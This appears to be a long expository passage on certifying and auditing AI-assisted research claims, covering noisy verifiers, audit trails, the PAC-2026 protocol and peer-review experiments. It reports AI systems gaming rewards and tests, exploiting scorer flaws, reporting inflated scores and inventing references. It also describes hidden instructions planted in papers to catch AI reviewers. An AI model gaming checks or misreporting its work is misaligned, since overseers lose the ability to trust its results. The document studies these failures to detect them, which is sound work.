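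The small models had already written the same kinds of wrong program before training, and their share did not grow over 400 steps. In the largest category of accepted errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there may have been no single trick to learn. Zhang does not claim that the result holds for larger models or longer training.

According to both studies, developers should not assume that a verifier's errors are random. Random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a test that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) correct the reward using separate rates of false acceptance and false rejection. Their model treats errors as random, so the correction probably works less well for persistent ones.

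Developers can look for persistent errors before training. Zhang sampled solutions from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong code. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) weakened an exact verifier in seven ways and trained models against each version. They could predict the type of failure from the verifier's errors and a short pilot.

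Research agents also exploit tests while they work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents prediction tasks that contained optional shortcuts. In one task, the same users or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a value instead of predicting it. This shortcut raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new users or devices. AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as exploiting a flaw. A rule in the prompt against such shortcuts reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%, although most of the agents had recognised the problem in their own transcripts. On the two tasks with a real pattern to learn, every run classified as cheating scored lower on the hidden test than on the public test, usually by a wide margin.

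Choosing agents by their scores does not always make them cheat more. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a search process repeatedly rewrote the agents' software and kept versions that earned higher grades. On programming tasks not used for selection, the cheating rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for a later one. The study does not identify which rewrites caused the fall, so a laboratory could not rely on a similar fall when selecting by another grade.

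### Public rules and sealed data

Outsiders need to see the rule to judge whether it was fair, but a proposer who can see every test can train on those tests. Proof checkers largely avoid this problem because knowing the rule doesn't help anyone get a false statement accepted, except in the rare case where the checker has a fault. By contrast, anyone who has the labels for a test of 4,000 images can score 100% on it.

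Keeping the whole rule secret would be worse than publishing it, because the company could not tell whether its method had failed or the laboratory had changed the threshold after seeing the scores.

A better arrangement is to publish the rule and keep the test data secret. In the invented example, the laboratory would publish the claim, the scoring program, the threshold, the number of attempts allowed, and how it collected the test images. It would withhold the images and labels and return only a verdict. It could also publish a *hash* of the withheld files, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. After a set number of attempts, the laboratory would release the old images and switch to new ones.

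The sealed data must not contain near-copies of the public data or the same shortcuts. If the laboratory splits one collection of images at random, near-copies can end up in both sets. Prasad and colleagues' hidden test worked because it left the shortcuts out. Whoever holds the sealed data must also be independent of the proposer.

Secrecy also hides mistakes in the test. Zhang notes that users of the extra programming tests have reported wrong reference solutions and wrong tests, which they could find because the tests were public. With sealed data, a true claim could fail because of a wrong label, and the proposer could not prove the error. Releasing each test set after its last use lets outsiders find such errors, so the laboratory can correct any verdict that depended on them.

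## What an outsider needs in order to audit a certificate

Once a laboratory releases its old test images, outsiders can look for wrong labels, but they need much more to check a whole certificate. A certificate is *auditable* if someone who trusts neither the proposer nor the verifier can recompute the verdict and dispute each step that led to it. In the invented example, the rival firm's auditor should be able to see which twenty models the laboratory trained, recompute both averages and apply the rule. She should also be able to object if the laboratory repeated a run that had not really crashed.

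### Transparency, reproducibility and truth

A laboratory can publish every file it has, and an auditor may still be unable to find the ones that support the verdict. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing a system for AI-assisted research, therefore distinguishes transparency from auditability. A transparent record is complete and legible, while an auditable one also lets a reader trace a claim to its analyses, reproduce them and challenge their assumptions.

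An ordinary agent log lists the agent's searches, the papers it retrieved and the code it ran, but usually not which of these supports which sentence of the report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of auditability: how many claims link to evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether the report shows conflicting evidence, and how much effort the check takes.

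Reproducibility is neither sufficient nor necessary for auditability. Anyone can reproduce the lucky best of ten runs from its code and seed, but an auditor who never sees the other nine cannot object to the selection. Conversely, nobody can rerun a laboratory's test of a model that the company has since withdrawn, but if the laboratory kept the model's answers, an auditor can still score them and apply the rule.

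A false claim can also receive an auditable certificate. Suppose the new training method is no better than the old one. With ten runs of each, luck alone will make the new method's average error at least 0.8 points lower in about 3 of every 1,000 tests. In those cases, the laboratory issues a certificate with a perfect audit trail, and an auditor who recomputes everything will correctly conclude that the laboratory followed its rule.

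A fault in the scoring can have the same effect. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written program for a benchmark about arranging tables so that language models can process them efficiently. The program ordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows, then restored the original headings, which left values under the wrong headings. The official scorer counted rows and characters but did not check the columns, so it gave the program 0.697. Anyone can recompute that score, but it isn't evidence that the program did the task. An auditor could discover the problem only by reading the code and questioning the scorer.

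### The contents of an audit trail

The laboratory's audit trail needs eight kinds of record. Most of the examples below come from the 75 AI-written papers that Meng and colleagues examined.

- *Versions of the claim and the rule.* The trail should hold the exact wording of both from before the first run, along with every later change. Rasheed and colleagues cite a paper by an AI system whose plan called for several versions of a test. The final code ran only one, but the paper still described them all, and nobody could discover this without the plan, the code and the paper.
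- *Data.* The auditor needs the training images, the test images and their labels, and a list of anything the laboratory removed. While the test is sealed, a hash of the files has to stand in for them.
- *Code and settings.* Five of the fifteen programs from one system, AutoResearchClaw, depended on files that the system had not included, so they crashed when the researchers reran them. Another system's program tuned itself only if a setting on the computer was switched on. It scored 26.26 with the setting on and 22.34 with it off.
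- *Random seeds.* Without them, an auditor who gets a slightly different score cannot tell chance from alteration. On one scheduling task, unseeded randomness alone moved scores by 2–3%.
- *Logs.* These record what each run did and produced. By querying such records, Queen and colleagues discovered that their own system had gained access to test data while developing a model. They found the round responsible, went back to an earlier saved state, closed the gap and repeated the affected work.
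- *Discarded runs.* One paper by Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the program submitted with it scored 22.79. The higher number came from a different version that the system had tried along the way. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a check for such selection that takes in every attempted experiment and its log as well as the finished paper.
- *Human interventions.* The trail should name whoever chose a hypothesis, excluded a run or edited the conclusions. Otherwise nobody can assess a claim that an AI system made a discovery by itself.
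- *Timestamps that the proposer cannot alter.* A company can change the dates on its own files. It can instead send a hash of each file to an outside service that records when the hash arrived, which doesn't require revealing the file.

Even genuine timestamps help only if someone checks their order. An earlier version of PAC-2026, a protocol for publishing AI-assisted claims, accepted a proof of a person's approval that was dated before the person made the decision.

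### What AI research systems release

Ding and colleagues checked what outsiders can inspect for 24 runnable research systems. One coder read each paper in full, including its appendices, and any released code.

| Released or disclosed | Systems (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 | 71% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 9 | 38% |
| How the system's results were selected | 16 | 67% |
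| At least one point where people take part | 21 | 88% |
| Any method for checking novelty | 9 | 38% |

Code is therefore much easier to obtain than records of its runs. The real gap may be wider, because the 38% counts any system that released either seeds or traces, and an auditor often needs both. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code still runs.

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. A second coder reclassified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the judgements about released material, but on only 60% of those about novelty checks and about the selection of results, and 50% of those about the level of autonomy. The second coder read only abstracts, which rarely mention seeds or selection policies, so the disagreement may be due more to this missing information than to errors by the first coder. Ding and colleagues treat the less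 reliable figures as directional and leave a second reading of the full texts to future work.

Automated research can avoid such gaps. Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s, belonged to a line of systems that logged their hypotheses and the origin of their results in machine-readable form.

### Chain-of-Evidence

Chain-of-Evidence is a standard for what such records should connect. Meng and colleagues, a team at Google, require every claim in a paper to trace back through recorded steps to a source. They distinguish four types of claim:

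| Type of claim | Example | What it must trace back to |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | An earlier study found the same effect | A real publication that supports the description |
| Numerical | The new method's average error is 19.2% | A recorded output, such as a log or a measurement |
| Methodological | Both methods had equal computing time | The code or configuration that was used |
| Conclusion | The new method is better on this test | Numerical and methodological claims that together support it |

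*Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) divides the standard into completeness (every claim has a chain of evidence) and correctness (the chain supports the claim). A paper that linked every claim to irrelevant files would be complete but not correct.

The team also designed an audit with four integrity checks, which anyone can apply to a finished paper and its code:

1. *Score verification* reruns the submitted program in the benchmark's official scorer and compares the result with the paper, allowing for random variation.
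2. *Specification violation* asks a language model several times whether the program breaks the rules of the task, for instance by exploiting the scorer, and takes the majority answer.
3. *Reference verification* looks up every entry in the bibliography in scholarly databases.
4. *Method-code alignment* asks a language model, again by majority, whether the paper describes the algorithm that the code contains.

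Five AI systems each wrote 15 papers, three on each of five problems in computing, such as moving data cheaply between cloud providers. ScientistOne, Google's own system, records the evidence for each claim as it works. Scores on one problem depended on the hardware, so scores could be verified for only 12 papers per system.

| System | Scores verified | Papers with rule violations | Invented references | Method matches code |
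|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The checks catch different failures. DeepScientist's scores were nearly all correct, but about a fifth of its references did not exist. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score within 3% of the true one but described an algorithm that did not appear in its code. Another reported 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because the system had presented an internal measure as the benchmark's score.

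The ranking is less reliable than the individual failures. The team that built ScientistOne designed the audit, chose the tasks and adapted the four rival systems to them. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the rivals' developers might have got better results. They also advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the others on rule violations and method descriptions, since most of its violations came from its poor fit with the tasks.

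ScientistOne's count of zero rule violations is also too low. The trick with the table columns appeared in one paper each from AI-Researcher, DeepScientist and ScientistOne. A majority of the five model judgements flagged it only for AI-Researcher, while two flagged DeepScientist's program and one flagged ScientistOne's. The researchers report all this, but by their own description of the code, each system had one violation. Although people confirmed every failure flagged by the first three checks, nobody has measured how many failures the checks missed.

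The audit also covers less than the standard does. It confirms that a cited paper exists, but not that the paper supports the sentence citing it, and none of the four checks tests whether a conclusion follows from the results.

A claim may be correct even if its record is missing. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count confirmed mismatches and unverifiable claims separately. They compared their own system, Xcientist, with three others on three computing tasks, giving each audit the same budget. The audits could not settle 7.2% of the records for Xcientist and 41.8% to 58.6% for the others.

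An AI model with web access then searched for more evidence on all 198 unsettled records. It judged 135 supported and 35 mismatched, and left 28 unsettled. Most claims with poor records seem to have been sound, though the researchers had to do extra work to establish this. People reviewed 20 records and changed six of the model's labels, five because the reviewers recovered records of completed runs. Like the Google team, Wang and colleagues were auditing their own system. Each system's papers also made different claims, some of which may have been easier to document than others.

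### When someone edits the claim after approval

Links from claims to evidence can go out of date. Suppose the statistician approves the sentence "on the named test, the new method lowers the average error from 20% to 19%". The company's press office then changes it to "the new method makes image recognition more accurate" and drops the note about scope. The approval, the data and the certificate are all genuine, but they apply to the old sentence.

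*Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* presents PAC-2026 as a remedy. The protocol computes a hash from the complete version that someone wants to publish, including the claim's wording, its evidence and the required runs. The press office's edit produces a different hash, so the old approval no longer matches. A version can be published only if it meets six obligations:

- *Evidence:* each claim links to the required evidence, and a checker can confirm that the evidence is authentic.
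- *Runs and files:* the record names every required run and its output files, or states that the run did not take place.
- *Measurement:* the record states whether the researchers measured a quantity. An honest "not measured" meets this obligation.
- *Authorisation:* a person with the authority to do so approved this exact version.
- *Presentation:* the page that readers see matches the approved claim, its limitations and its current status.
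- *Later history:* challenges, corrections and withdrawals add entries to the record without overwriting earlier ones.

Each check returns "pass", "fail" or "cannot verify", so an auditor can see which obligation failed and argue about that one. A permit requires all six checks to pass, and the publisher can use it only once. To publish a new sentence, the press office would have to get it approved and run all six checks again. However, the presentation check reads data fields that the publisher has registered, so it could pass a limitation stored in a hidden field that no reader sees.

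The developers described the protocol's logic in ten simplified mathematical models and had a program check every state those models could reach. None of the 110,764 states broke the rules. They also built 76 deliberately unsafe versions, and each failed in the expected way or exposed the expected blind spot. These tests are good evidence that the rules fit together within the ten models, but they do not cover the software that would apply them.

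Another test paired programs that write records with programs that check them, and all four pairings gave the expected result in each of 183 scored cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because before the test the developers had used AI to revise all three versions of the software, partly to match one another and the known outcomes. A further 57 cases did not count towards the score. The programs disagreed on 21 of these, all of a type that the developers had withdrawn before the test. In one unscored case, all four pairings returned a pass although the specification did not make clear what should pass. The paper cites Knight and Leveson's experiment as a reason not to treat such agreement as independent confirmation.

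Nobody outside the project has yet written a version from the specification alone and tested it against the original. Nobody has tried these records at a journal or laboratory either, so it is unknown whether they help reviewers notice an out-of-date approval. Torsten Olivi Tiltack, the lead author, coordinates projects that use the wider protocol and expects to join a company that has implemented it. These ties make outside tests more important.

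### Records that are consistent and fabricated

Suppose the laboratory never trained the ten new models, but invented their scores, wrote logs with plausible running times and calculated the averages correctly. If an honest laboratory could have produced the same files, nobody can detect the forgery from the files alone. A hash shows only that nobody has altered the files since it was computed. Dong's program for tracing numbers to their sources failed on a simple version of this problem, in which every file repeated the same wrong value.

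The argument does not apply to records that the auditor can recompute. Suppose the laboratory invented five of the ten scores. After receiving the trail, the auditor picks three of the ten runs at random and retrains those models with the stored code and seeds. She has a 92% chance of picking at least one invented score. This check works only if a rerun with the same seed gives nearly the same score. It does not work for a chemical yield or a patient's response to a drug, because neither has a seed and repeating the experiment produces new data.

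The best protection for such records is a copy held by someone else. An instrument can send its readings directly to an archive that the laboratory does not control. A company that rents out processors also keeps its own record of their use. Suppose the trail lists twenty training runs of five hours each, or 100 hours in total. If the bill is for 50 hours, at least half of the runs cannot have happened as described. If it is for 180 hours, the auditor can ask what the other 80 were for, and may discover discarded runs.

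An outside register also lets an auditor check for challenges recorded after publication. Under PAC-2026, a company could show an auditor an authentic history that ends with "published" and withhold a later entry recording a challenge. The history would pass every check, because nothing in it shows that it is incomplete. If a third party holds the register, the auditor can look up the latest entry herself.

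In *Proof of Verification*, Yu (2026) proposes using existing systems to record who checked a claim, how they checked it, and what happened to the claim later. Crossref, which registers scholarly publications, already holds more than 1.1 million records of peer reviews, and ORCID gives researchers permanent identifiers. Both readers and search engines could see the resulting records. Yu does not argue that the records would establish whether a claim is true, and lists gaming, capture by powerful groups and loss of privacy among the ways the system could fail.

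Third parties make fabrication harder because a forger needs their help or has to deceive them, but they cannot rule it out. An archive will preserve the readings from a contaminated sample, or from one that someone swapped before the measurement. PAC-2026 likewise does not protect against collusion or against false information that enters every record at the start.

### Private models and data

A hospital usually cannot publish its patients' records, and AI companies keep the internal parameters of many of their models secret. If auditing a certificate required releasing everything, no certificate for research on such data or models could be audited.

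The laboratory can publish a hash of a confidential file and let an auditor inspect it later under controlled conditions. The auditor can then confirm that the file has not changed since the hash was published, but not that its contents are true. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* recommends that the verdict remain "cannot verify" until someone has authenticated the required material. Like the "insufficient evidence" verdict that Kalkar and colleagues favour, this will delay some true claims, but it stops a proposer from gaining by declaring awkward files confidential.

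Closed models are harder to audit because people can reach them only over the internet, and the company can change or withdraw them. If the model is still available but its answers vary, the auditor can run it many times and test whether the new answers follow the same distribution as the stored ones. If the company has withdrawn the model, the auditor can only check the laboratory's calculations from the stored answers.

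Controlled access weakens auditability because only approved outsiders can dispute the verdict, especially if the proposer decides whom to approve. An independent archive could approve auditors instead, under published conditions, and let a second auditor examine the same files if the first one's findings are disputed. METR and Redwood Research had no such arrangement when they investigated at OpenAI.

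### Audit trails that nobody reads

A complete audit trail can be too long for a person to check. Queen and colleagues note that a scientist reviewing an AI research project by hand might have to read millions of lines of logs and code before each decision. DiscoveryAgent therefore saves the state of the project at every step and provides *audit agents*, AI models that answer questions about the saved records and rerun analyses.

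When the researchers planted errors in the claims, an audit agent found them with an F1 score of 96.5%. An F1 score is high only if the agent flags most of the planted errors and most of its flags are correct. Scientists who worked with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the material by hand. The second group had only the paper and the code, so access to the saved records may explain part of that gap. Dong's checker caught planted bugs far more often than natural ones, so the audit agent may do worse on the errors that research agents actually make. An auditor who relies on an AI model to read the trail also has to trust that model, which may make the same mistakes as the proposer.

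Ma proposes reducing how much a reviewer has to read by adding a *blueprint* to each paper, a small graph that shows how the argument fits together. Its nodes are mainly claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions, and its links show which nodes support or contradict others. A reviewer can pick one claim, inspect only what it depends on, and attach an objection to that exact point. Simple software can flag some faults, such as a claim marked "supported" with nothing linked to it.

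In the training example, the claim that the new method is better would rest on the two averages and the assumption that both methods were tuned with equal care. An auditor who saw that assumption would know to ask for the tuning records first and could skip most of the logs.

A short summary works well in formal mathematics, where readers can examine the statements and let the kernel check the much longer proofs. No program checks that a blueprint's evidence supports its claims, so a reader who skips the underlying files trusts whoever drew the graph. Ma accepts that people can fabricate a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose, and that an author can hide the hardest part of an argument inside one large node. A blueprint would still make each commitment explicit, so a reviewer could challenge it without first reconstructing the whole argument. Ma has built a prototype but has not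 yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers time or help them find more errors.

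## Peer review as certification

For most published claims, the only certificate is acceptance by a journal or conference. In peer review, an editor sends the manuscript to specialists, called referees or reviewers, and uses their reports to decide whether to accept it. The referees are the verifiers, and the editor applies the certification rule. Readers rarely see that rule in writing, and they usually have too few records to reproduce the decision.

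### What referees check

Referees mostly work from the manuscript. They judge whether the question matters, the answer is new, the methods suit the question and the conclusions follow from the results. They rarely rerun the code or inspect the raw data, because this can take days, usually nobody pays them for it, and the authors may not have supplied the files. A referee can notice a badly designed experiment, but usually has to trust that the authors ran it as described and left nothing out.

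*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2021 NeurIPS review form, on which referees gave each paper one overall rating from 1 to 10 and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. The three lowest confidence levels all include the sentence "Math/other details were not carefully checked" in their descriptions, and a referee could recommend acceptance at any of them. The overall rating combined originality, quality, clarity and significance, so an exciting idea could make up for a weak experiment.

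### Who chooses the referees and who sees their reasons

Authors do not pay their referees, so peer review is more financially independent than most evaluations of commercial AI systems. At a journal, an editor chooses the referees, sometimes from names that the authors suggest. At NeurIPS, volunteers called area chairs recommend referees, lead the discussion of each paper and propose a decision. These referees do not know who wrote the paper.

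Referees are less independent in other ways. They come from the same field as the authors and tend to share its customs, such as leaving an older method on its default settings. Some also compete with the authors. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to review other submissions, as Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports, so many referees compete for places with the authors they judge.

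Journals usually keep referees' names secret so that a junior researcher can criticise a senior one without fear of revenge. Many also keep the reports secret, which protects unpublished ideas and spares rejected authors embarrassment. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers but keeps those of rejected papers private unless the authors choose to release them. An auditor who finds a fault in an accepted paper can therefore read the reviews to see why the conference accepted it, but often can't check whether the conference rejected another paper for the same fault.

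### Two committees judging the same papers

The organisers of NeurIPS have twice tested whether a second committee would reach the same decisions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 test, in which the organisers randomly divided the referees into two committees and sent about 10% of the 1,678 submissions to both. The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

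Beygelzimer and her fellow organisers repeated the experiment in 2021. They randomly picked a tenth of the submissions, recruited twice the usual number of referees for each, and split them at random between two copies of the paper. The committees did not know that a second copy existed. Of the 882 papers in the analysis, both committees accepted 99, exactly one accepted 203, and neither accepted 580. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers. If each had accepted the same share at random, the expected disagreement would have been 35.1%.

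The figure of 23.0% makes the process look more consistent than it was, because most papers were easy to reject. Also, 118 of the 580 count as agreement only because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers. The other committee would have rejected 50.6% of accepted papers. Agreement was even lower on papers chosen for special presentation. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with only three in common.

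These numbers can be turned into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose that 22.7% of the papers deserve acceptance, that each committee accepts 22.7% of the pile, and that the committees err independently. To produce the observed overlap, each committee would have to accept about 68% of the deserving papers and 9% of the rest:

0.227 × 0.68² + 0.773 × 0.09² ≈ 0.11, or about 99 papers in 882

Nearly a third of accepted papers would then be undeserving. If the committees share some mistakes, they are less accurate than this.

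But "deserving" is partly a matter of taste. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in the 2014 recommendations to subjective opinion. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs about the split decisions, 48% of their answers were that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement.

Some splits did concern whether the work was sound, with one committee finding a wrong proof, a flaw in the method or a close earlier result that the other had missed. NeurIPS rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the organisers considered them fatally flawed. It would have published all four if only the more lenient committee had reviewed them. The experiment could not count false claims that both committees accepted, because these appear in the results as agreement.

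### Counting errors in accepted papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon et al., 2025) found that the average number of objective mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The study counted only mistakes with a clear right answer, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated table, and excluded problems with novelty, writing and experimental design.

An AI tool checked 2,500 papers from two conferences and a journal for mistakes. One copy of GPT-5 listed possible mistakes in each paper, and a second copy removed those it judged to be false alarms and marked those that might affect the results. The tool flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and at least one that might affect the results in 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers. Most of the flagged mistakes were minor, and more than half concerned mathematics.

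Members of the team checked 316 flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the tool found 60% of them. If both rates held for NeurIPS in 2025, the average of 5.9 flags per paper would include about 4.9 real mistakes, and the average paper would contain about 8. The true number could be higher if the tool, like Dong's checker, finds planted mistakes more easily than natural ones.

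The rise in mistakes is less certain than their existence. The team did not report the tool's error rates separately for old and new papers, so it may catch more mistakes in recent ones. Later files also included long appendices more often, although the count rose even when the tool read only the first ten pages. Nobody ran the tool on the manuscripts before review, so the study can't show whether authors now make more mistakes or referees catch fewer.

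### AI-written papers under review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the AI Scientist, which chooses a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports that the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test. The referees knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones.

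One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as arranged beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers therefore never gave it the final review, in which they could still have rejected it.

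The test showed that an AI system can cheaply write a paper that referees will recommend at a modest venue. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* puts the cost at about $140 and the time at 15 hours. The test did not show how often the system succeeds. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three average papers would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance. People also chose what to submit. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an earlier report on the experiment, the team picked three of about forty ideas, ran each several times and submitted the best manuscript from each.

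Acceptance also did not show that the result was sound. The paper reported that a technique meant to help a model handle new arithmetic expressions did not work. When the team read the code, it found that about 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, so the test partly measured memorization. Neither the team's summary of the referees' comments nor the two reviews it printed mentions this overlap. One of the two referees recommended acceptance but chose a confidence level meaning that they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

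Autoscience, a startup, reported a higher success rate for its agent, Carl. According to Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*, ICLR workshops accepted three of Carl's four papers, and these went through the final review. Undark (2026) notes that the papers had "varying levels of human input". Sakana AI describes a rival group, apparently Autoscience, whose members wrote the related work section and polished the language themselves. By Sakana's account, the track that accepted those papers had lower requirements, and its referees had on average recommended rejection. Both companies want to be seen as first, so neither is a neutral judge of the other. Buntz reports that a later full-length paper by Carl, accepted at another ICLR workshop, needed only small edits to citations and formatting.

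### AI-written reviews and invented references

Referees also use AI. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as entirely AI-written, according to 24 Chasa's *Скандал в света на ИИ*. The accuracy of that figure depends on how often the detector is wrong.

ICML ran a randomised experiment in 2026 with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. Some reviewers were banned from using language models, and others were allowed limited help from them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no difference between the two groups in scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted using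 one in a way the policy forbade.

The experiment therefore measured the effect of the policy, not of AI use. If many reviewers ignored the ban, the two groups may have worked similarly, and the policy would make little difference even if AI use changed the reviews a lot. Only 1,486 people answered the survey, and those who broke the rules may have been less willing to reply.

The organisers also hid instructions in the papers telling any AI model that read them to put certain phrases in its review. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* says they checked about 800 suspicious reviews by hand and rejected about 500 papers that the reviewers responsible had submitted. The essay calls this absurd, because reviewers will search for hidden text next year and will still have the workload that drives them to AI. It seems right that reviewers will search for the text. The method can catch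 only reviewers who give a model the original file, so the number caught is a poor estimate of how many used AI.

Three AI-written reviews of one paper would be worth fewer than two independent ones if their errors were as correlated as those of the *SynthAVE* judges. AI reviewers may also make different kinds of mistake from people. The AI Scientist includes an automated reviewer, which Yamada and colleagues tested on papers from ICLR 2025 and compared with the human committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Both had a balanced accuracy of 66%, which averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, but their errors ran in opposite directions:

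| | Recommended papers that the conference or other committee rejected | Rejected papers that the conference or other committee accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Human committees | 17% | 52% |
| Automated reviewer | 52% | 17% |

Yamada and colleagues call the two comparable, which is reasonable for predicting decisions. A certification rule has to avoid false acceptances, and by that standard the automated reviewer was much worse. Newer models may do better. AI reviewers are also vulnerable to authors who try to influence them, as Ananya (2026) describes in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

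Semafor reports that one AI conference found hundreds of apparently invented citations in its papers. This is one of the easiest faults in peer review to fix, because a program can look up every reference in minutes. An invented reference in an accepted paper therefore suggests that nobody checked. Fraud on a larger scale is harder to detect one paper at a time. In 2023, according to Semafor, a single publisher retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles.

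### Registered Reports

Ordinary referees see the results before they decide, so they can favour a paper because its findings are exciting. Authors know this, and may leave out experiments that failed. A *Registered Report* removes that incentive by fixing the decision before the results exist:

1. The authors submit the question, the hypotheses, the methods and the planned analysis.
2. Referees review the plan while the authors can still change it.
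3. If the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results.
4. The authors collect the data and write the paper.
5. Referees check that the authors followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the data. They may not reject the paper because the hypothesis failed.

In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. If both groups had tested equally good hypotheses, and ordinary papers differed only because negative results went unpublished, 44 of every 100 hypotheses tested would succeed and 56 would fail. A 96% success rate in print would then mean that only about two of the 56 failures were published.

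That calculation probably overstates the effect, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt. More than half of the reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the earlier result. But even among those that were not replications, only half of the hypotheses were supported.

In another 2021 study, Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate 29 Registered Reports and 57 comparable papers. The Registered Reports scored higher on rigour and overall quality, and about the same on novelty and creativity. This is evidence against the worry that setting a plan in advance makes research dull. Authors had chosen the format themselves, though, so some of the difference may be because more careful researchers chose it.

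Registered Reports, in which a journal promises to publish a study based on its plan, were designed for slow experiments. An AI agent can run a computer experiment in an hour, see the result and then submit the "plan". Referees would need to insist on data that does not yet exist or that someone else has sealed. Otherwise, the promise to publish would reward the selection of results that it was meant to prevent.

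### The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven problems. Its current rules, which it adopted in 2018 and set out in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, treat peer review as only the first step. A solution must meet four conditions:

- *Publication.* It has appeared in a "qualifying outlet", normally a refereed journal of worldwide repute with a named editorial board and a published process for expert review.
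- *Waiting time.* At least two years have passed since publication.
- *General acceptance.* Mathematicians around the world accept it. Clay may consider what independent researchers have written about it, conferences on it and awards for it.
- *Faithfulness.* It answers the questions in the official description of the problem.

Clay then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, to examine the solution before it makes a decision.

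The rules are strong on independence. Authors may not submit solutions to Clay or send it supplementary material, so the evidence has to come through journals and other mathematicians. Anyone can also confirm that the required two years have passed. But Clay alone decides what counts as general acceptance, and it may change the rules. It gives the authors no explanation and keeps its deliberations secret for fifty years unless its governing bodies agree to release them, so outsiders can't check why it accepted or rejected a solution.

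AI systems have now produced solutions to two of the problems. OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof of September 2026 concerns a fluid with an outside force acting on it. The official description allows such a force, but many experts had in mind a fluid without one. Scientific American concluded that the problem "as written, is solved", though perhaps not the one experts imagined. The question of whether the wording faithfully captures the intended problem thus arises in plain English, before anyone translates the problem into Lean.

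OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* takes this as a sign that the company doubts whether the result meets the criteria. That inference seems weak, because the rules have no procedure for claiming a prize, and Clay monitors the field and decides for itself. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on the version of the problem without a force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the paper relied on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

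The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof a day later. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and separate proof checkers validated the proof's roughly 17 million lines.

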